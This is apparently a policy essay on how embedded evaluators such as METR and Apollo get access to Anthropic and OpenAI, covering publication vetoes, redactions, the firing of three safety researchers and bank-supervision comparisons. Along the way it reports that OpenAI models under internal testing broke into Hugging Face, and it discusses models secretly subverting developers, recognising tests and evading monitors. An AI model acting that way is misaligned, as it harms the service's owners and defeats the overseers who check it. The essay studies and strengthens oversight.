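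SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. CNA reported that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish once the review is done. SecureBio therefore has a reason to be gentle, because Anthropic must approve the text and will then decide whether to promote SecureBio. It makes sense to test a new partner's discretion before trusting it with more secrets, but Anthropic could remove most of that pressure by publishing the conditions for promotion and limiting them to matters such as security and technical accuracy.

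The tiers also give Accenture's firm Faculty less freedom to publish than METR for now, even though Anthropic pays Faculty and not METR. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had worked out access or reporting. In October it described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessments

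OpenAI instead gave each of its four assessors a separate subject under the agreements it signed on 16 November. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can talk to researchers and, depending on the task, use saved versions of models from training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. Few outsiders have ever had access to some of these resources.

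Apollo has the most clearly defined assignment. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

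Apollo plans two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. For the first stage, it will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, the kind of evidence Apollo called for in July. OpenAI can still withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and METR will be able to examine records of those attempts. Within that run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked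 to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment that would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and a developer may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing anything similar. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns.

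None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. METR can do this at Anthropic, where it has the right to publish about the company's practices as well as its models. This omission probably matters more than any difference in equipment. The Hugging Face incident raised questions about how OpenAI supervised its tests, and studying a model's training data would not answer them.

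Narrow assignments are a reasonable choice because an evaluator with six weeks and no fixed question may produce a collection of anecdotes, whereas readers of Apollo's reports will be able to see which of the four claims it confirmed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that this kind of verification comes too early. She argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo's four claims are an attempt to provide the structured claims she finds missing. Her objection applies more strongly to the choice of claims, since nobody can write a claim about a danger that nobody has noticed.

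An evaluator can't always know which documents it needs until it has read some of them. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had allowed only the first visit, they would have had to write their report from an incomplete record.

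### The terms side by side

METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. The table compares these proposals with the terms the two companies adopted.

| Clause | METR's proposals | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
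|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The evaluator would survey misalignment broadly, including internal incidents | METR, across risks, incidents and company practices | Both sides, in advance; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Who may be interviewed | Staff, in private | Staff can talk to METR as to a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
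| Duration | None reported | None reported | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks; none reported for METR or Goodfire |
| Veto over publication | Evaluators would publish promptly | None for METR; first-tier evaluators need approval | No approval of the full text, but some kinds of finding need OpenAI's confirmation or must stay private |
| Grounds for redaction | None reported | Narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some architectural details | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
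| Right to describe limits | Openness about access limits and redactions | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |
| Grounds for ending the contract | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The rules on interviews differ in ways the table doesn't show. Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee can't report something discreetly if the employer must be informed first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale,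 told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Her reading fits the detailed terms, which offer conversations with researchers to Apollo and Transluce but don't list them for METR.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack either, which staff use for everyday messages. Von Arx considers this a glaring omission, because Slack would show evaluators what employees tell one another. Messages are more likely than formal records of a team's decisions to show who had doubts. OpenAI has a fair reason to refuse full access, which would also expose personal remarks, legal advice and plans for unrelated products. It would have less reason to refuse access to the channels where staff discuss the training run or the monitors under assessment.

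OpenAI also lets Apollo publish what it learns in conversation only if Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for proof in the logs, if its access covers them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer said.

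The rule has advantages because engineers can be mistaken, and a written confirmation is better evidence than an overheard remark and puts the company on record. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard to ask for the attestation. When only a few approved employees know about the monitor, OpenAI may be able to guess who spoke. Apollo and OpenAI could reduce this risk by sending such requests through a lawyer or mediator who does not pass on the details to the engineer's managers, and by agreeing that Apollo may ask for the relevant logs without giving a reason.

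How a contract can be ended deserves as much attention as the veto, because a company that can't block a critical report may still be able to end the evaluator's access the week after it appears. Reports on the two arrangements mention neither a notice period nor permitted grounds for termination. A sound clause would set a fixed term, allow early termination only for a stated cause such as a security breach, and let the evaluator publish what it had already found. OpenAI's fixed periods offer some protection if the company can't cut them short, but Apollo will have to think about renewal within four months.

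### Three dismissals

On 1 October, while the companies were still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR and Redwood.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In its statement of 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter.

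Balesni and Korbak gave a different account. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He added that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it.

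The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a leak inquiry, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September The Information had published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators suspected the information had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face logs. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had first removed company secrets from it.

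OpenAI has published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to investigate a leak, and disappearing messages make it harder for an honest employee to prove they contained nothing improper. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling of information went "beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This implies that contact with evaluators was at least part of the case against them.

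The dismissals may affect other employees regardless of who is right. Someone who reads that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, without a written explanation, can't know which conversations are safe, and the simplest response is to say less. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. Still, the fear they describe is a predictable response to the dismissals, and an evaluator would have trouble detecting it because frightened employees rarely say they are holding back.

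OpenAI's list of approved employees may help a little, since people on it know they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't tell them what they may say. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors, which would benefit both sides. The rules could name the approved channels, list the excluded subjects and protect employees from punishment for good-faith answers to evaluators' questions. OpenAI could then discipline someone for a real leak without alarming everyone else. Evaluators would also need a way to receive confidential reports from staff, which the current rule for unapproved employees makes very difficult.

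### Whether the access will deepen

OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors already have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said the assessors had contributed to the protocols.

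The lack of a common standard explains why the four agreements differ so much, but it is a weaker excuse for their restrictions. When OpenAI signed, the evaluators' letter had been public since September, and METR's proposals and Anthropic's terms for a month. OpenAI could have adopted METR's request for private interviews without waiting for an industry body to endorse it. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

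Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to quietly walk back. He thinks embedded auditing fails if the company hires auditors for a specific job instead of giving them an employee's access. Other critics are milder. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, finds METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. Mowshowitz is glad they exist and stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to accept them.

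The milder view seems right about the work itself, because Apollo and METR could learn a lot even within these limits. But Korbak is right about the promise, since few employees have jobs in which they can talk only to approved colleagues and never read their messages. OpenAI has widened access before, when the Hugging Face investigators needed more time. Its most specific commitment to do so again is to Transluce. The two intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see more models and learn how test results influence release decisions, which the first four assessments leave out.

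## Publishing findings a company may dislike

An evaluator with a contractual right to publish may still be lenient with the company it evaluates. Its published work can help show whether it is. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, five times between October 2025 and November 2026. On the day of the fifth review, it also published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the first four reviews, METR agreed that the risk in question was low. This agreement is weak evidence about its independence, because the risk may have been low. The criticisms METR published, and what Anthropic did about them, are better evidence.

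### The pilot of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team could read the unredacted draft, the internal team's review and sample data from Anthropic's tests from 20 August. METR also listed the assumptions its conclusions would rest on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. To catch misstatements, it sensibly asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had managed to interview only one by the time it published.

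Anthropic corrected a factual error after METR asked about it. Anthropic first answered that training put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply learn not to write them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

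METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might act on bad aims almost instinctively, without writing out any reasoning that someone could catch. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. METR attributes the decrease to improvements in Anthropic's text, but Anthropic may also have persuaded the reviewers to drop some issues. Readers can't tell how much each contributed, because METR published the counts but not the issues it dropped.

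### How METR judges a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR applied four criteria, which it has used since:

- Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: does the removed text fit the reason the company gives in public?
- Balance: is the company's interest in secrecy reasonable when set against the public's interest in knowing?
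- Materiality: does the removed text bear on any point where the evaluator disagrees with the company?

In the pilot, Anthropic removed fairly small amounts of text, such as details of how it filters training data and how its models differ from one another. It marked each gap, so readers knew that the rest was intact. METR accepted both stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. Only the details comparing Opus 4 with other models mattered to METR's assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and the final version told readers what kind of estimate METR had seen. METR could not verify the estimate directly.

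The materiality of a redaction deserves the most attention from readers. Even when a company has an excellent reason for removing a passage, the public may be unable to check a conclusion that depends on it.

### Two versions of one review

METR published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026. One covered the text METR received on 11 February, and the other covered a revision Anthropic sent on 3 March after reading METR's draft. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, lists every issue METR dropped because of the revision, including two significant and six minor ones. Readers can therefore see which faults Anthropic fixed, which they couldn't do in 2025.

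METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its two main objections were that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The follow-up may have put pressure on them. Even at face value, the survey is weak evidence, because if about 17% of all staff thought the model could do this, a random sample of 16 could still include none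 of them.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private. Some answers were reassuring. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of them, but people had done a basic check of those. Another answer revealed flaws in a test of covert sabotage, which made METR slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic's report contained none of this, so there was nothing to redact, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. A rule that covers only redactions does not cover evidence the company never put in its report.

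The five redactions were modest, and METR thought that disclosing the redacted text would do Anthropic some harm and teach the public little. But it found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm to itself.

Anthropic also had a general veto over the review. It didn't use it, and METR only reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. But a veto can distort what the public sees. If a company blocks the two harshest of ten reviews, readers see only the eight milder ones and have no reason to suspect there were others. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR said it wanted to move towards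 a publication review limited to redactions, and by October Anthropic had given up its veto over METR.

### An argument that didn't support its conclusion

METR gave its harshest verdict on 8 May 2026. It found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied on another staff survey, which had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that METR criticised. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it fully, and it counted one missing survey answer as a negative one.

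METR wrote that if it had had only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR was criticising an argument here, which means following the company's reasoning and showing where it fails. Building an independent case takes deeper access and much more work, because the evaluator has to decide what evidence would settle the question, collect it and defend an answer. An independent case is also more vulnerable to redaction. Anyone can follow METR's complaint about a survey that Anthropic described in public, but when a company removes evidence that only the evaluator has seen, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it.

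Anthropic fixed the miscounted answer. METR still found in its updated review that the report did not adequately support the conclusion, and it recommends that readers use the original review, which covers Anthropic's original text. This is a good practice because otherwise a company could keep a fault out of the record by correcting it before the review came out. However, it may make companies less willing to show evaluators rough drafts.

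The May review is good evidence that METR will embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic did not retaliate by cutting off access, and in August it gave METR access to far more of its internal data. But METR had still agreed that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

### The August risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, which came out in August 2026. On 20 October it published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, much as in May.

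The review of 5 November, on automated research, was more awkward for the company. Anthropic had said publicly that AI sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version read by METR was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

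The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but only someone with both versions could see how much it left out. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, and few companies would want an outsider to call their risk reporting understated at such a time.

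### The assessment with most of its evidence removed

On the same day, METR published its own independent case. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

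METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and its detailed description of the data it had seen. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on the missing material, which they did. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the assessment, includes METR's explanation that a table shows which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

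METR acknowledged that the public version lacks what it calls evidence transparency, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Another competent team might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outsiders cannot check this.

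Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a serious argument, strongest for methods that a rival could copy and weaker for measurements of the speedup's size. It gives no reason to hide the evidence from people who don't build AI.

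McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Dario Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down. The headline finding was therefore a fairly weak test of METR's independence. The companion review was a much better test because it criticised how Anthropic had described its progress to the public.

### What companies have been allowed to remove

OpenAI's November 2025 policy on external testing also provided for a review before publication, saying the company supports testers publishing their own work once it has checked the work for confidentiality and accuracy. An accuracy check can catch real mistakes, but it needs limits, because a company may sincerely regard an unwelcome interpretation as inaccurate. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted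 and said none of it affected the conclusions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside four companies, divided roles more strictly. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What it removed or changed | Effect on the conclusions |
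|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI could approve or refuse the text | Details of the list of assumptions, long extracts of the model's reasoning, context about an interim report | None, according to METR |
| Review of the pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic could review the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing | None |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it | The wording of one minor issue | None on any major conclusion |
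| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could withhold non-public evidence | Evidence they did not approve for disclosure | None, except where the report says so |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Some key findings rest on hidden evidence |

In most of these cases, companies had broad powers but used them lightly until METR's evidence concerned something rivals would badly want to know. An evaluator should therefore judge a contract by the most it would let the company remove, because relying on the company's past generosity is risky.

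### Six days to investigate a break-in

The Hugging Face investigation was a test of whether outsiders could publish something useful quickly. METR took no payment for it. The three investigators had six days on site at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and published just over a month after the break-in. On 28 July METR had listed the questions that a thorough investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need, so readers could compare the result with that list.

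AI agents can read 1,300 transcripts far faster than three people can, but they may overlook the same kind of evidence every time. A person can check for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts the agents considered unremarkable. If the agents had missed something important in 5% of those, a sample of 60 would include at least one such transcript about 95% of the time. Investigators who do a quick investigation should report the size of this sample along with their findings.

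The investigators worked without a fee, so they had no payment to lose, but they still needed OpenAI to supply the evidence, and some of it came late. If they had promised to publish by a fixed date, every day that OpenAI took to find the data would have left them less time to read it. A publication deadline should therefore limit how long the company can review the finished report, and let the evaluator decide when its work is finished.

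### A clause that would work

These cases suggest a clause along the following lines:

1. The company has ten working days to propose redactions to the evaluator's report. The evaluator may then publish. The company can't veto the report or change its conclusions.
2. The company may remove only details that would help someone misuse a model or attack its systems, trade secrets that a competitor could use, personal data, legally privileged material and information it holds in confidence for others. It gives the ground for each redaction and, where possible, supplies a summary or a range of figures instead.
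3. For each main conclusion, the evaluator states whether withheld evidence was unimportant, helpful or essential. This includes anything the company told it privately.
4. A named public authority receives the unredacted report on the day of publication and keeps it confidential.
5. A neutral person, whom both sides choose before the work begins, rules on disputed redactions within five working days. In the meantime the evaluator may publish without the disputed passages and mark them as disputed.

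Ten working days is a realistic review period. METR sent its Opus 4.6 reviews to Anthropic on 4 March and published them eight days later. A company can fairly ask for longer to review a hundred-page report, since a hurried reviewer will probably remove too much. It also needs time to fix any security flaws the evaluator finds. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and another three, with a Redwood researcher, attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The clause could allow the same delay for details of security flaws while the rest of the report appears on time.

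Nobody can foresee every secret, so a closed list of grounds for redaction may miss some. A company can deal with this by excluding a few subjects from the evaluation at the start and saying so, as Anthropic did when it excluded particularly sensitive topics from METR's interviews. The list should not include embarrassment, legal exposure or the share price. But even a closed list would have permitted many of the November redactions, because evidence about the causes of faster research is plausibly a trade secret. The duty to supply a summary would probably have helped more. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic described the kind of evidence it had removed without revealing the evidence itself.

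Describing redacted information can itself reveal a secret, as METR found. Rating each redaction as unimportant, helpful or essential to the conclusions reveals very little, and it lets readers see which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR's Frontier Risk Report did something similar in a sentence near the top, stating that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

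Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. The company declined because the redacted material could accelerate other developers. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could still disclose the report confidentially, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena the company for the report.

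Byrne is right that Anthropic's reason applies to publication, not to a confidential reading. The company can still reasonably worry that each extra copy makes a leak more likely, and that a government might pass what it learns to its own country's developers. If every interested legislature asked for the report, dozens of copies would circulate. It would be safer to choose in advance one body that already handles such secrets, such as CAISI for an American company or AISI for a British one, and let legislators question its staff in private. Whether that body must act on what it reads is a separate matter for the law.

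The main argument against having a neutral person is that one more outsider sees the company's secrets. But she needs to read only the disputed passages and the text around them, on the company's premises, and she can agree not to work for a rival for some years. In March she would have had little to do beyond correcting a label or two and perhaps restoring part of one passage. In November, when METR could only tell readers that the evidence was missing, she could have gone through the report line by line and asked Anthropic which figures a competitor could really use.

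## Keeping evaluators independent and accountable over time

METR has had staff inside Anthropic for only a few months, so nobody knows how its judgement will hold up after several years there. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks, and those examiners have a long record to learn from. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, thinks the comparison reflects badly on Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotate their staff, whereas METR has six people who must keep up with a large volume of internal documents while designing their own tests. Krell is right about the numbers, but large American banks also had resident teams before the 2008 financial crisis, and the examiners still missed a great deal.

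### Examiners inside the banks

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later testified that Dudley wanted complete candor. According to Common Dreams (2014), Beim's 27-page report described managers who weakened findings through consensus decisions and layers of vetting, and examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some staff thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One told Beim that he "saw the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

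Much of this happened inside the New York Fed, after the examiners had done their work. An examiner could find a problem at a bank, and her own managers could then edit it out. An evaluator's managers could weaken a report in the same way before the developer saw it, and a contract that stops the developer from changing conclusions wouldn't prevent this. Beim's report is based on what staff told him, so it can't show how often findings were removed.

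In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding before they fired her in May 2012. The New York Fed denied that the finding and her firing were connected, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, and after the recordings came out in 2014, one senator at a U.S. Senate hearing feared that the New York Fed had gone back to business as usual.

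In 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, asked outsiders to review its work. Most were senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, countries whose big banks had come through the financial crisis well. They warned in their report (OCC, 2013) that examiners who spent many years at one bank could "get stale", become too familiar with its middle managers, and assume its controls were adequate because they had seen no others. This could happen even to an examiner who never did anyone a favour. The reviewers wanted the OCC to move most resident examiners into its own offices and rotate all of them between banks, while keeping a core team that knew each bank. They based this advice on their experience and only nine days on site, not on measurement.

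The OCC (2014) agreed to rotate large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks, and to gradually reduce the number on site. It also decided to expand its group of specialists who compare banks with one another to 100 people, up from 21. At the time, about 130 of its 580 large-bank examiners worked in shared OCC offices, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*.

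Moving examiners proved much harder than adding specialists. In a follow-up published by the OCC (2016), reviewers found that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked on the banks' premises. The new rotation policy excluded unionised staff and let people change jobs within one bank's team without ever moving to another bank. The specialist group was a success, however, and the reviewers thought supervision had improved overall.

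In 2016, the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. A 2017 review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator that supervised the bank, found that its own staff had known since 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales incentives and had not followed them up properly. The OCC's examiners had better access than any AI evaluator has had, so more access would not have solved the problem.

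### What familiarity costs and what it buys

The best measurement of how familiarity affects evaluators comes from factory inspections. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections in 66 countries by a company that checks suppliers' working conditions for global brands. They compared the number of violations that different teams reported, allowing for differences between the factories. Teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before, when they had less experience or training, and when the factory paid for the inspection. Inspectors were not assigned at random, as pollution auditors were in the Gujarat study, so unrecorded differences between factories may explain part of these results.

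Familiarity with a site and experience of the job therefore have opposite effects on what inspectors report. Replacing a veteran with a beginner could make a company's inspections worse, so the better choice is a veteran who is new to that site.

Evidence from financial auditing gives less support to rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over after five years, although the firm can stay. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no decline in audit quality over those years and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look. *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning* (Bhat, Desai and colleagues, 2023) found that banks set aside more money for bad loans the longer the same partner had audited them. One would expect a captured auditor to let the bank set aside less. Bhat and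 colleagues think the partners may have come to know their clients better, though a larger reserve is more cautious and not always more accurate.

Changing the whole audit firm has bigger drawbacks. Italy has long required it, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that audits there were worse in the first three years after a change. New auditors don't yet know where a client's problems tend to be. New bank examiners probably have the same difficulty. Research summarised by Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA, 2026) suggests that weak management often shows up before a bank's finances deteriorate. A newcomer needs far longer to judge the managers than to read the accounts.

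The most damaging mistake in a handover is to lose all the evaluators at once. In 1983 the agency that supervised American savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the supervisory staff did not move. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that the institutions they had supervised raised their risky real estate investments by about 7 percentage points as a share of assets. About 24 more of these institutions failed than otherwise would have, costing the insurance fund $5.4 billion. This was a collapse of supervision rather than a planned rotation, so it shows the worst that a bad handover could do.

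Still, the expectation of rotation can improve an inspector's work. Loan officers at one commercial bank reported more bad news about their borrowers when they expected a colleague to take over soon, presumably because the colleague would have found it anyway. This may also be why Gipper and colleagues saw no decline over five years, since every partner in their study knew a successor was coming. An evaluator can get some of this benefit with little effort by naming the next team leader early and giving her the complete files.

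### Staff who move between the two sides

Several people have moved from evaluators to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested one of Anthropic's models in 2024. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months. When Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published a paper together in July 2025, Korbak was at the UK's AISI and Balesni was at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, and they were among the researchers it fired in October 2026. Others have moved from AI companies to evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

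There is no evidence that any of them did a company a favour. A former evaluator who joins a company may well question the limits on evaluators' access, as Balesni says he did at OpenAI. But a few well-known cases can't establish how common such moves are or how they affect evaluations, so the best evidence again comes from older inspection systems.

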